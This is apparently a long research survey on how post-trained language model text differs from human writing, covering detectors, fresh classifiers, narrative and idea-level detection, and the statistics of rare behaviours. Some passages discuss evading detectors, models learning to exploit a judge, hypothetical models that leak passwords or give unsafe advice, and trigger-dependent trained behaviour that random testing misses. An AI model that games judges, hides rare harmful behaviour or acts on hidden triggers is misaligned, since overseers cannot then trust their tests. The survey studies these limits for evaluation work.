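The answers became more alike in meaning, but not in wording. On story prompts, the Think version's variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This seems to contradict the earlier comparison of essays, which found models as varied as people in meaning and much less varied in style. But those essays covered many topics, so any two were far apart in meaning, while Karouzos and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt. They also measured wording by counting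 word sequences, which can miss a shared style.

Karouzos and colleagues compared post-trained models with base models, not with people, so a 62-point loss of variety doesn't measure distance from human writing. A base model's answers can be more varied than people's, and some loss of variety would then bring them closer to human answers. The loss would clearly increase the distance only where people's answers vary more than the post-trained model's.

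Training can improve a model's answers without making them less varied. In the story comparisons, though, judges preferred the Think and Instruct versions to the base model over 97% of the time, while the RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety but won only about half the time. But *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports a way to increase both quality and variety. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B, which is already post-trained, to name a shade of blue 100 times, it gave 18 different answers. They then trained it with an extra reward for responses that differed from one another and met a quality standard. The new model named 40 shades when its instructions assigned it different role numbers, and its average score on general tests rose by 10 points. The researchers didn't check whether 40 is closer than 18 to the number of shades 100 people would name.

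In Anand and colleagues' experiment, removing one direction from the Tulu-3 model after supervised fine-tuning lowered Pangram's detection rate by 12 to 59 points, depending on the genre. After DPO and reinforcement learning, removing a direction had almost no effect except on news. The later stages had made the model's style harder to remove with a single direction, but they hadn't made its text more human, since Pangram still detected the finished model's text 99% of the time. OLMo-3 didn't follow this pattern. In most genres, removing a direction after supervised fine-tuning made its text slightly easier to detect.

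### Detectability before and after RLHF

Xu and Zubiaga tested the effect of the stages on detection itself. They compared the base model Llama-7B with a version that had supervised fine-tuning and another that also had RLHF, on two tasks. The AUROCs were:

| Task and detector | Base | Fine-tuned | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
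| Answering questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the first task, each stage made the text easier to detect. Xu and Zubiaga attribute this to longer and more repetitive output. The share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.42 in the base model's text to 0.24 after fine-tuning and 0.18 after RLHF.

Length may explain much of the trend. The base model often gave very short answers, such as "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus", while the RLHF model wrote a paragraph. Both detectors did better on longer text, as detectors generally do, and longer text also repeats more word sequences. The human texts for this task were expert answers to biomedical questions, so the detectors may also have picked up differences in subject.

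On the second task, the human texts were answers from the same question-and-answer websites as the training data, so the match was closer. RLHF didn't make the text easier to detect on this task. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell slightly, but with only 100 texts on each side, each figure is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.05. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that RLHF itself makes text more detectable. Anand and colleagues' comparison is stronger because they controlled for length and used the same openings.

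### Are detectors just built to catch assistants?

A detector may have a low detection rate on base-model text simply because all its machine-written training text came from assistants. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) say in *Pangram 3.1* that Pangram generates all of its detector's machine-written training text itself. They don't list the models it uses, but the ones they mention are assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

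Classifiers that do train on base-model text can usually detect it. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, trained a separate simple classifier for each of six models, using 3,750 human and 3,750 machine texts. The classifiers used the activations of BERT, an older language model. They were 95.9% accurate on text from GPT-2 and 97.2% on text from MPT-30B, both base models, and between 90.5% and 98.8% accurate on text from the four post-trained models. These results put the two base models at least 0.92 and 0.94 from human text, far more than the 0.09 that Pangram's verdicts could show in Anand and colleagues' comparison.

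The texts came from RAID, a public collection of texts written by 11 language models. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to detect machine text in the same collection. Pangram's entry, which had been trained on difficult examples from RAID, caught 99.3% of the machine texts with a false-positive rate of 5%. Base models wrote about 35% of those texts. Even if every text it missed was by a base model, it would still have caught about 98% of the base-model texts.

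But RAID's settings make base-model text easier to detect than it has to be. In half of the settings for open-weight models, the model always picks the most probable token, which tends to make base models repeat themselves. On a measure of how much a model's texts overlap with one another, the three base models scored 19 to 24, compared with 8 for people and 5 to 9 for the chat versions of two of them. A detector could catch many of these texts by their repetition alone. Anand and colleagues used ordinary sampling and discarded texts that had broken down, so their base-model text was harder to detect for reasons unrelated to a detector's training.

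Better evidence comes from Ippolito and colleagues' classifier, which put untruncated GPT-2 text at a distance of at least 0.6 from human text. GPT-2 is much weaker than the base models in the newer studies, so the distance may be smaller for those models. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* suggests that newer detectors may be improving. In its tests on different prompts, Pangram 4 labelled 7 of 30 continuations by Llama-3-8B and 11 of 30 by Qwen3-8B as AI-written.

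Evidence that doesn't depend on commercial detectors also supports a real shift away from human text. Post-trained models shared less wording with the pre-2023 index in every genre, and Reinhart and colleagues found that base models' grammar was closer to people's. A post-trained Llama model also overused hundreds of words compared with both its base version and the human originals. Blicharz and Grunwald found a distinct trace of post-training as well. Of the activations their classifiers relied on most consistently, 30–36% came from BERT's last layer for the post-trained models, compared with less than 14% for the base models. The study included only two base models, so this could reflect some other difference between the models.

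Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector in Anand and colleagues' comparison that didn't flag post-trained text more often than base-model text. Because it isn't trained on assistant text, its result is weak evidence that the gap comes from detectors' training. The evidence is weak either way because Fast-DetectGPT also wrongly flagged more human texts than the better detectors did.

Post-training probably gives models a recognisable style that people's writing lacks, and commercial detectors are especially good at spotting it. Base models probably differ from people in other ways, which these detectors often miss. It is harder to establish which kind of model writes less like people overall, because classifiers that identify both kinds almost perfectly can't rank them. A fairer comparison would train equally strong classifiers on short passages from each kind of model, with the same openings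 and sampling rule.

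## If a detector fails, does the model write like a human?

If a detector can tell a model's texts from people's, the texts differ, but a detector's failure doesn't show that they are alike, because another detector might easily tell them apart. Pangram missed 30 of the 297 author imitations in Epoch AI's test and about nine in ten of the base-model texts that Anand and colleagues gave it, but neither figure shows that those texts were close to human writing. Training a new classifier on the texts in question is a better test. Researchers who did this with nine open models, four of them base models, could still tell all nine models' texts from people's, even after a lot of work to make them sound human.

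### Fixed detectors and fresh classifiers

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram took most of its scientific abstracts for human writing. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, found that it labelled only 34% of them as AI-written or AI-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram did much better on GPT-5.4 after an update in May, but the model hadn't become less human in the meantime. (Pangram itself reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text around the time of the release, so the length of the abstracts or the researchers' prompt may have made detection harder.)

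A detector can miss a new model because many rules would separate the human and machine texts it was trained on. Suppose people write short replies, an old model writes long replies with bullet points, and a new model writes long replies without them. "Flag anything long" and "flag anything with bullet points" both work perfectly on the old model, but only the first works on the new one. A developer who tests only on the old model can't tell which rule the detector has learned. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, detectors usually caught at least 89% of sentences by the model that had supplied their training text. But a detector trained on Llama 3.3 70B caught only 55% of sentences by another open model, gpt-oss-120b.

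Fixed detectors can also go wrong when human writing changes. Ren and colleagues used abstracts from 2010 to train the mixture method described earlier. It attributed 2.3% of human sentences from 2010 to a language model and 15.1% of human sentences from 2020.

A classifier two-sample test trains a new classifier on the two collections being compared, instead of using an existing detector. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tried both approaches on tweets about 11 controversial topics. GPT-4o wrote one set of tweets, then was fine-tuned on 2,000 human tweets and wrote another. GPTZero was 94.5% accurate on the ordinary model's tweets but 49.4% accurate on the fine-tuned model's, which is no better than guessing. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's tweets was 71.6% accurate, so their distance from human tweets was at least 0.43, whereas GPTZero's accuracy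 would have given a lower bound of 0.

Training a detector on text from a closely related model works less well than training it on text from the model it has to detect. Dawkins and colleagues retrained one small Llama model on 800 human tweets and a copy of it on 2,000. A classifier trained on the first model's output detected that model's text with 86.4% accuracy, while one trained on the copy's output detected it with 78.2% accuracy.

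A fixed classifier is still useful for checking whether a model has lost particular habits. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one to distinguish people's answers to questions from those of two unmodified assistants, and its AUROC was above 0.99. After they trained the assistants on human answers, the same classifier distinguished them from people less accurately, so the retrained models had lost some of their original habits. The classifier couldn't show whether they had picked up new ones, because it hadn't been trained on their text. Yuan and colleagues therefore also measured the length and variety of the answers, and both had moved closer to those of human answers.

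### The Computational Turing Test

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues tested whether models can stand in for people on social media. They took 20 replies from each of 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum, and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. Nine open models then each wrote a one-sentence reply to the same posts in the style of the original user. Eight of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and one had 70 billion. The prompt included a ChatGPT-written description of the user's interests and style.

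For each model and platform, they trained a BERT classifier on the model's replies and an equal number of human messages, then tested it on messages left out of training. Averaged over three runs, the accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform, which implies a distance of at least 0.7.

Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies more human:

| Change | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
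|---|---|
| Adding the description of the user to a bare request | little effect, sometimes an increase |
| Adding ten of the user's own replies | down 2–6 points |
| Adding relevant earlier posts by the user | down a further 2–10 points |
| Training the model on the platform's replies | mixed, with increases for several base models |
| Generating 20 replies and keeping the least detectable | typically down 5–10 points |

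With the best combination for each model, accuracy was 70–80% overall. The distance was therefore still at least 0.4 to 0.6 for single replies.

Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. With the best prompts, but before picking among 20 replies, the classifier was mostly 75–85% accurate on them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was no harder to detect than the 8-billion one, though one pair of models is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

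This adds to the earlier evidence that classifiers trained on base-model text can detect it, even though commercial detectors label most of it as human. But the base models here had to follow a description of a user and write one sentence, so the test doesn't measure how far their ordinary continuations are from human text.

The study's design may also account for some of the measured distance. The human messages were a random sample, so they weren't replies to the same posts the models answered, and people weren't limited to one sentence as the models were. Word count was one of the more useful cues on Bluesky and Reddit before the improvements. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.8, which makes text more predictable.

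### Harder to detect, but still different

A model can be harder to detect than another and still differ from people in more ways. Pagan and colleagues counted words in 194 categories, such as affection, optimism and politics, and tested whether each category was more or less common in a model's replies than in human ones. Before the improvements, the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus were among the hardest to detect, but also among those that differed from people in the most categories. This is possible because one strong habit, such as adding emojis, makes individual replies easy to identify, while small shifts in many topics barely help a detector judge one reply but show up in averages over thousands.

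The number of categories in which the models differed from people isn't comparable between platforms, because the samples differed in size. It was highest on Reddit, which had 9,840 replies per model, and lowest on Bluesky, which had 1,180.

The improvements removed many of these differences but also changed which cues best identified the models' replies. Before them, hashtags and emojis were among the best cues on X. Afterwards, average word length was the best cue on all three platforms, and the toxicity of the replies remained useful.

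Low detectability also came at some cost in meaning. Pagan and colleagues measured how similar each reply was to what the real user had written, on a scale where 1 means the same. These are the medians:

| | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one reply | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best setup, least detectable of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Best setup, closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

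Most of the drop from the first row to the second came with the improved prompts, before any selection. Selection mattered because the least detectable reply was also the closest in meaning only 5–10% of the time, when chance would give 5%. The last row overstates how well the model would do in practice, since it requires knowing the user's real reply in advance. Two people answering the same post would also say different things, so we can't tell how low these similarities are without knowing how similar two people's replies would be.

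Style and meaning don't have to conflict. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate particular people, rewarding it when another language model mistook its reply for the real person's. Its replies were about as close in meaning to the real ones as those of a model trained specifically for similarity. In chat conversations, its replies were also harder to tell from a person's than the other model's were.

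### When low detectability becomes the goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Detectability has this problem because a detector can miss a machine-written text either because the text is like human writing or because it is odd in a way the detector can't detect.

Suppose 80% of a model's replies have habits that a detector recognises, 10% are odd in ways it doesn't recognise, and 10% are just like human replies. If the detector never flags a human reply, it shows a distance of at least 0.8, close to the true distance of 0.9. If the developer then discards every flagged reply, the detector catches nothing and its lower bound falls to 0. But half of the remaining replies are still odd, so the true distance is 0.5. Training the model to avoid being flagged could be worse. If odd replies are easier to produce than human ones, the model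 may learn to write only odd ones. The detector would still catch nothing, and the true distance would be 1.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) measured this effect with a related target. They trained a small model to write the next line of everyday conversations, and a second language model scored how well each line matched the meaning and information of the real one. The scores rose throughout training, but the average log-probability that the trained model gave to human lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4, or to −10.2 if the model could reason before replying. In a blind comparison on 100 conversations, human judges never preferred its lines to the real ones. When the researchers instead trained the model to raise the log-probability of human lines, it reached −1.24, and judges preferred the model's line about half the time.

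Log-probability can also miss large differences between a model and human writers. A model that writes exactly like people half the time and produces nonsense otherwise gives every human text half its proper probability. This lowers the log-probability by only 1 bit per text, even though the distance between the two distributions is 0.5.

Wang and colleagues ran into Goodhart's problem in early experiments, when their model learned to seem more human to the judge than real people did. They capped the reward to discourage this. In a later test, people still picked the final model's chat replies as the real user's 57% of the time. A perfect imitation would get 50%, so the model's replies still differed slightly from people's, in a way that happened to look more human. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model trained this way may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

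A partial remedy is to test the text with a different classifier from the one it was optimized to fool. Pagan and colleagues used a simple classifier, based on features such as word length and emoji count, to pick the least detectable replies. They then tested those replies with BERT, which could still distinguish them from replies written by people.

### What a convincing negative result needs

To show that a model's text is close to human text, a researcher should train several kinds of new classifier, because each can rule out only the differences it can learn. Some differences appear only across a series of texts. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) classifies whole series by how they vary over time. Its classifier recognised about 81% of the human series and more than 90% of the machine ones, which implies a distance of at least 0.7. The paper put each author's texts and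 their machine counterparts together in either the training or the test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising authors.

The researcher should also state the sample size and the test's power. By the formula given earlier, a test needs about 4,300 test texts for a 95% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 52.5%. A report that a classifier "did no better than chance" on 100 texts is therefore almost no evidence against a small advantage of this kind.

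That formula doesn't account for a classifier having too little training data. A researcher can check the whole procedure by introducing a known difference, such as replacing 10% of one batch of human texts with text from an easily detected model. If the procedure detects the change in 19 out of 20 trials, it has about 95% power for differences of that kind and size, though it may still miss subtler ones.

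Finally, the researcher needs the human-against-human comparison described earlier. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) makes this comparison using the squared MMD of linguistic features. The value for two human samples fell sharply as the samples grew from 50 to 400 texts, so the paper used 600. At that size, the value for two human samples could be up to about 0.0025 by chance. Every model the paper tested was further than that from human text in every type of writing.

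Pagan and colleagues report no such baseline. They could have trained BERT to separate their random human messages from the real users' replies to the test posts. Any accuracy above 50% would have shown how much subject matter and sampling contributed to their results.

In Wang and colleagues' Reddit study, people picked the model's reply as the real user's in 50% of 600 judgments, with a margin of error of about five points, so they seemed unable to tell the two apart. But the judges were ordinary readers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at least as good as they were at identifying the real user in most of the comparisons. Wang and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the replies, so one trained on them might still separate the model's from the users' easily.

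## Do the differences go beyond wording?

Machine-written and human texts differ in content as well as wording. A classifier given only a story's narrative choices, or only an outline of a document's points, can separate most machine-written texts from human ones. It was once reasonable to expect the differences to be limited to wording, because chatbots seemed to differ from their base models mainly in stock phrases.

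### The case that only style differs

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares base models with their post-trained versions by giving both the same preceding text and checking whether they rank the same next token first. They do at most positions. The disagreements mainly involve discourse markers, transitional words and safety disclaimers, and they matter most early in a reply.

This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it a style of answering. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) traces the hypothesis to an experiment called LIMA, in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a base model into an assistant. If the hypothesis is right, and base models write much as people do, chatbots should differ from people mostly in style.

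Later work supports part of this. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds to a base model only the shallow part of what post-training teaches, and finds that the tokens this changes mostly organise the response. But these tokens can affect the substance too. In one example, starting with "To find" led the model to work through a problem step by step, a habit that made correct answers more consistent. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* also concludes that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier findings suggested.

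Comparing models token by token can hide a difference in content, because both models predict each token from the same preceding text. Suppose a post-trained model writes "She forgave him and they drove home" where the base model would have written "She left him and took the car". The models predict different second words, but once "forgave" is in the text, both may predict the rest of the sentence. The comparison then finds only one changed token, even though the two stories end differently. Token-by-token comparison also measures models only against each other, so it can't show how far either is from human writers.

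### One-word answers

A one-word answer leaves almost no room for style. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", up to eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

Parikh compared the models with American students surveyed around 2004. The students had listed as many members of a category as they could, and Parikh used each student's first answer. In the 20 categories that the surveys shared with the census, the most common answer made up, on average, 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For trees, 31% of the students said "oak", so the pooled models and the students are at least 0.64 apart on this question. The models also rarely gave some answers that were popular with the students. "Orange"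 was the first fruit for 14% of the students, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

The comparison is loose, since the students were making lists and came from a narrow population. But neither the one-word instruction nor counting multiple answers from each model explains the gap. Without the instruction, "oak" was still 95% of the models' answers. When each model had one vote, as each student did, the top answer got 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students' in the 14 categories with full human data. Some differences come from people's circumstances. When listing countries, 66% of the students put the United States first, presumably because they lived there, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

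No single answer would identify its writer as a model. When each model had one vote, 92% of the votes went to answers that at least one student had also given. The models differ from the students in how often they choose each answer, and the census detects this only by collecting many answers.

The census also shows that comparing top-ranked tokens can miss a model becoming more likely to give conventional answers. Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, after each stage of training. In 68% of categories, the base model's first choice among the leading candidates was the most popular answer across the 105 models. After supervised fine-tuning, that figure was unchanged, but the popular answer's share of the candidates' total probability had risen from 44% to 58%.

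### Narrative choices in fiction

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) looked for differences in content in long texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a prompt of up to 120 words from each of 10,272 published short stories. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from the prompts. The full set, including the originals, had 61,608 stories, averaging almost 5,000 words.

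They turned narrative choices into data as follows:

1. GPT-5.1 summarised 600 of the stories in a fixed template covering characters, plot, setting, order of events and so on.
2. It compared the six stories for each prompt, without knowing who wrote which, and proposed multiple-choice questions that might separate them. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions.
3. Gemini 3 Flash answered every question for every story.
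4. A classifier learned to separate human from machine stories using only the answers.

The researchers set aside 47 questions that concerned style or depended on it. With the other 257, the classifier had a macro-F1 score of 93.2% on new stories. Its balanced accuracy was also 93.2%, so the narrative choices alone put the human and machine stories at least 0.86 apart. These are some of the choices that separated them:

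| Narrative choice | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| The story refers to other works by name | 47% | 24% |
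| Emotions appear mainly as bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |

None of these choices is unusual for a person. About half of the narrators in the human stories also comment on the theme, so the classifier has to combine many slight differences. The human stories also varied more. On average, they were 22% further from the centre of their group than the machine stories were from theirs.

A classifier given only the 39 style questions scored 85.8%. This doesn't mean that narrative separates people from models better than style does, because there were far fewer style questions and they covered only part of style. A classifier that counted words and word pairs scored 99.7%, though word counts reflect subject matter as well as style.

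Because language models both wrote and answered the questions, Russell and colleagues checked the answers. Gemini's answers across five runs had an agreement score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two people answered 240 of the same items for 12 stories. They agreed with Gemini at an average of 0.84 and with each other at 0.74. Matching the human and machine stories by length did not change the classifier's score.

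These checks don't rule out all influence from style. Gemini read the full stories, so machine-sounding prose could have affected its judgement of, say, how moralising a story was. To test this, the researchers had Gemini remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults from 278 of its own stories. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, which suggests that the result depends little on those faults. But Gemini also wrote the edited prose, so other features of its style could still have affected the result.

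The boundary between narrative and style is also debatable. Describing fear as a tightening chest counts as a narrative choice here, but many readers would call it style. Plot questions are more clearly about content, and a classifier that used only those questions scored 74.5%.

### Separating the ideas from the prose

In most comparisons of human and machine text, whoever decided what to say also wrote the sentences. A detector trained on such texts can use the content, the wording or both, and its accuracy won't show which. Testing it on texts whose content and wording come from different sources can separate the two. When a model writes up a person's plan, the detector should flag the result if it relies on wording but not if it relies on content.

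Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, built a detector of the second kind. They define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, such as its claims, its events and their order. They used Gemini models to reduce about a million web pages to outlines, then to paraphrase the outlines to remove the original wording. Each item in an outline has a role, such as "Evidence" or "Rebuttal", and a short description. They then trained a model, IdeaLens, to predict from the outline whether Pangram had labelled the page as human-written or AI-written. As a control, they trained ProseLens, which used the same starting model, pages and labels but was given the full text.

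The two detectors mostly agree when one source supplied both the ideas and the prose, and differ when the sources are mixed. These are the average shares of documents flagged as AI across the researchers' test collections:

| Ideas | Prose | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Model | Model | 91.1% | 98.9% | 97.3% |
| Human | Model | 5.3% | 49.3% | 56.2% |
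| Model | Human | 68% | 0% | 8% |

The prose detectors flagged only about half of the texts in the third row, partly because some were human texts that a model had only polished.

A dataset called IdeaShift varies how much of the plan comes from a person. Rajendhran and colleagues took 237 human-written web pages and had GPT-5.6 models write a new version of each from six increasingly detailed prompts:

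| What the prompt contains | IdeaLens flags | Pangram 4 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document and broad subject | 94.9% | 100% |
| Also genre, audience and tone | 91.1% | 100% |
| Also the main themes | 86.1% | 100% |
| Also the order of roles | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| Themes and the full outline | 23.6% | 98.3% |
| The full outline, with an instruction to add nothing | 6.8% | 92.4% |

Longer prompts alone don't explain the fall. When the plans came from 263 machine-written pages instead, IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6% of the new versions at every level of detail. The low figure in the last row partly results from the test's design, because a model that follows an outline exactly produces a text with nearly the same outline, and IdeaLens had already classified almost all of the original human pages as human. The middle rows are more informative. Even when the models were given a person's themes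 and order of roles, they filled in the details in a way that IdeaLens usually flagged as machine-written.

The reverse case, a model's ideas in a person's prose, is much rarer in existing data. For the TwiceTold dataset, 17 computer science students and faculty wrote 50 stories from outlines of GPT-5.6 Sol's stories, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 34 of the 50, while ProseLens flagged none and Pangram 4 flagged four. Most of the stories IdeaLens missed had speculative or fantasy elements, and their writers had generally added events or details about the setting.

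With only 50 stories, the true rate could be from 54% to 79%. Some of the signal came from names that GPT-5.6 Sol favours, such as "Mara" and "Bellweather". Replacing the names of people and places lowered IdeaLens's average probability of AI ideas from 80% to 69%. The dataset has no stories that these writers planned themselves, so it can't show how often IdeaLens flags their own ideas. IdeaLens flagged only 0.1% of the published human stories from *StoryScope*, but those authors were presumably more experienced.

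Rajendhran and colleagues also examined which ideas IdeaLens classifies as human or machine-made. Human ideas tend to include details that affect the author's conclusion. One camera review says that the battery and memory card are impossible to reach when the camera is on a tripod. Machine ideas more often include details that would suit any similar product, such as good sound quality in a speaker. They also tend to go beyond the evidence and leave out drawbacks.

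### Frontier models as idea detectors

General-purpose models can make the same distinction without training on Pangram's labels. Desai and colleagues asked them to judge separately whether a human or a machine came up with a document's ideas and which of the two wrote its prose. On 860 documents, GPT-4o was 54% accurate about the ideas, IdeaLens 86% and Claude Fable 5.2 97%, averaged over the four combinations of human or machine ideas and prose. Fable 5.2 recognised the model's ideas in 98% of the TwiceTold stories, but other leading models varied widely, with Gemini 4 Argon lowest at 30%.

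In their explanations, the models mention many of the same cues as the earlier studies. They treat explicitly stated themes and morals as signs of machine ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ones. This agreement isn't fully independent, because the three studies share several authors and Desai and colleagues used both the *StoryScope* and TwiceTold stories.

### Could the outlines or the labels be misleading?

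Outlines might keep traces of the original wording, so IdeaLens could still be detecting style. Paraphrasing the outlines removed most of this wording, and fewer than 1% of their five-word sequences still appeared in the original documents. But Pangram 4 could still partly separate human from machine outlines, with an AUROC of 0.73. In actual use, IdeaLens is run on unparaphrased outlines, which keep more of the original wording.

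Other tests suggest that style leaking into the outlines isn't the main signal. Paraphrasing the source documents before making the outlines left 98.6% of IdeaLens's classifications unchanged. The method also works in 24 languages, although IdeaLens received only English outlines. IdeaLens flagged 95.3% of documents that a model wrote from a one-line description and 0.7% of those the model wrote from a person's outline.

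The order of the roles in an outline contains none of the original wording, but it also helps distinguish the pages that Pangram labels human from those it labels AI. A separate classifier that saw only the sequence of roles had an AUROC of 0.91, which puts the two groups at least 0.58 apart. However, the sequence also shows the number of roles, which reflects a page's length.

Another problem is that Pangram's labels reflect who wrote the prose, not who had the ideas. If someone gives a chatbot detailed notes and publishes the result, IdeaLens learns to classify that person's ideas as machine-made. If people use chatbots most for generic web pages, IdeaLens may also have partly learned to recognize the typical content of those pages. IdeaShift and TwiceTold reduce this concern because the researchers knew where the ideas in the new texts came from.

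*StoryScope* compares authors who had their own plans with models that had prompts of at most 120 words to work from. Each prompt was also supposed to include the story's theme. One, for example, includes an instruction to explore how a case changes a scientist's view of the living and the dead. A model that has just read the theme may be more likely to state it, which could explain part of the gap in thematic commentary.

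IdeaShift suggests that a slightly fuller prompt wouldn't remove the difference, since IdeaLens still flagged 79% of the texts when the prompt included a person's themes and order of roles. But IdeaShift's plans also came from finished documents, so it doesn't test what a model would do with a writer's own notes. Student essays are a fairer comparison because the assignment exists before anyone writes, so no prompt has to be reconstructed from a finished text. In the GEDE collection, IdeaLens flagged 99.4% of the essays that models wrote from the assignment and 0.1% of the students' own. The outlines of the models' and students' essays are therefore at least 0.99 apart.

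IdeaLens is worse at detecting stories by the newest models. It caught 51–79% of stories by four models released after its training data ended, compared with 97% of the machine stories from *StoryScope*. The newer models' ideas may be closer to human ones, or IdeaLens may be out of date, as older prose detectors were with new models.

### Content and conduct

Models choose different content from people, at least in the stories, essays, web pages and one-word answers that researchers have compared. But all of these are texts written on request. None of the studies put people and models in the same situation and compared what they did, and Parikh notes that the census doesn't cover conduct over a longer conversation. The studies therefore don't show whether a model that tends to write tidy endings would also handle a user's files differently from a careful person.

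The number of words that differ also doesn't measure differences in conduct. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* counts safety disclaimers among the stylistic tokens, and a refusal to help with something dangerous may take only a few words at the start of a reply, which is a minor difference by token count. Measuring conduct would require recording how often people and models take particular actions, such as reporting their own mistakes, and comparing the rates.

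## Can a dangerous difference go undetected, and can a detectable one be harmless?

Both can happen. Detectability depends on how often a model writes something people wouldn't, while danger depends on what happens as a result. Suppose four companies each use a model to answer customers' emails, and each model writes exactly as the company's staff would, apart from one habit:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
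|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | Uses twenty ordinary words half as often again as the staff do | Tells most customers with a faulty gas heater to keep using it |
| Hard to detect | Signs off with "Cheerio" once in 100,000 emails | Sends a customer's password to a stranger once in 100,000 emails |

If the staff never do either thing in the bottom row, those two models are equally far from them. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, so an odd sign-off counts as much as a leaked password.

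### Harmless habits can make detection certain

Suppose the staff use each of the twenty words, such as "also" and "overall", once per 1,000 words, and the model uses each 1.5 times per 1,000. Together, the twenty words make up 2% of the staff's text and 3% of the model's. The model matches the staff in everything else, including what it promises and refuses.

If the words occur independently, their count in a text of N words roughly follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 0.02N for the staff and 0.03N for the model. The best detector flags a text when the count is above

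(0.03 − 0.02)N / ln(0.03/0.02) ≈ 0.0247N.

| Words of text | Expected count, staff | Expected count, model | Best accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 63% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 84% | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 300 | 99.9% | above 0.99 |

Few emails are 10,000 words long, but a detector could combine a hundred short ones to reach that length. It would then identify the model almost every time, even though no customer was treated differently.

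The accuracy doesn't show that the habit is harmless, though. The table would be the same if the twenty words were ones like "safe" and "guaranteed" in emails about faulty heaters, so someone has to look at what the detector found to judge whether it is harmful.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a model writes like the staff except that, with probability ε, it does something else. If H is the distribution of the staff's texts and D is the distribution of the exceptions, the model's distribution is

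M = (1 − ε)H + εD.

Then M − H = ε(D − H), so the distance between M and H is ε times the distance between D and H, and can't exceed ε. For the leaked passwords, ε is 1/100,000, so the distance is at most 0.00001. If one email is equally likely to have come from the model or a human, no detector can identify its source correctly more than 50.0005% of the time.

Testing many emails helps less than one might expect. The chance that 10,000 of them contain no leak is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. A tester who finds 10,000 clean emails can exclude, with 95% confidence, only those leak rates that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time:

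(1 − p)^10,000 < 0.05, which means p > about 3/10,000.

That limit is 30 times the true rate. The tester would need about 300,000 emails to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. But a model that sends a million emails a day would leak about ten passwords a day.

These numbers assume that the tester recognises every leak. A tester who notices only half of them needs twice as many emails. The number rises much further if people sometimes make the same mistake. To distinguish a model that leaks twice per 100,000 emails from staff who leak once per 100,000, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of success, a tester would need more than three million emails from each.

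### Behaviour that depends on the input

Random sampling cannot detect a behaviour that needs a trigger the test prompts lack. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They trained a small Qwen model with a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that identified it as ChatGPT, and the training gave it a preference for wolves. When they later asked about its favourite animal under the same system prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned a wolf, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's default system prompt.

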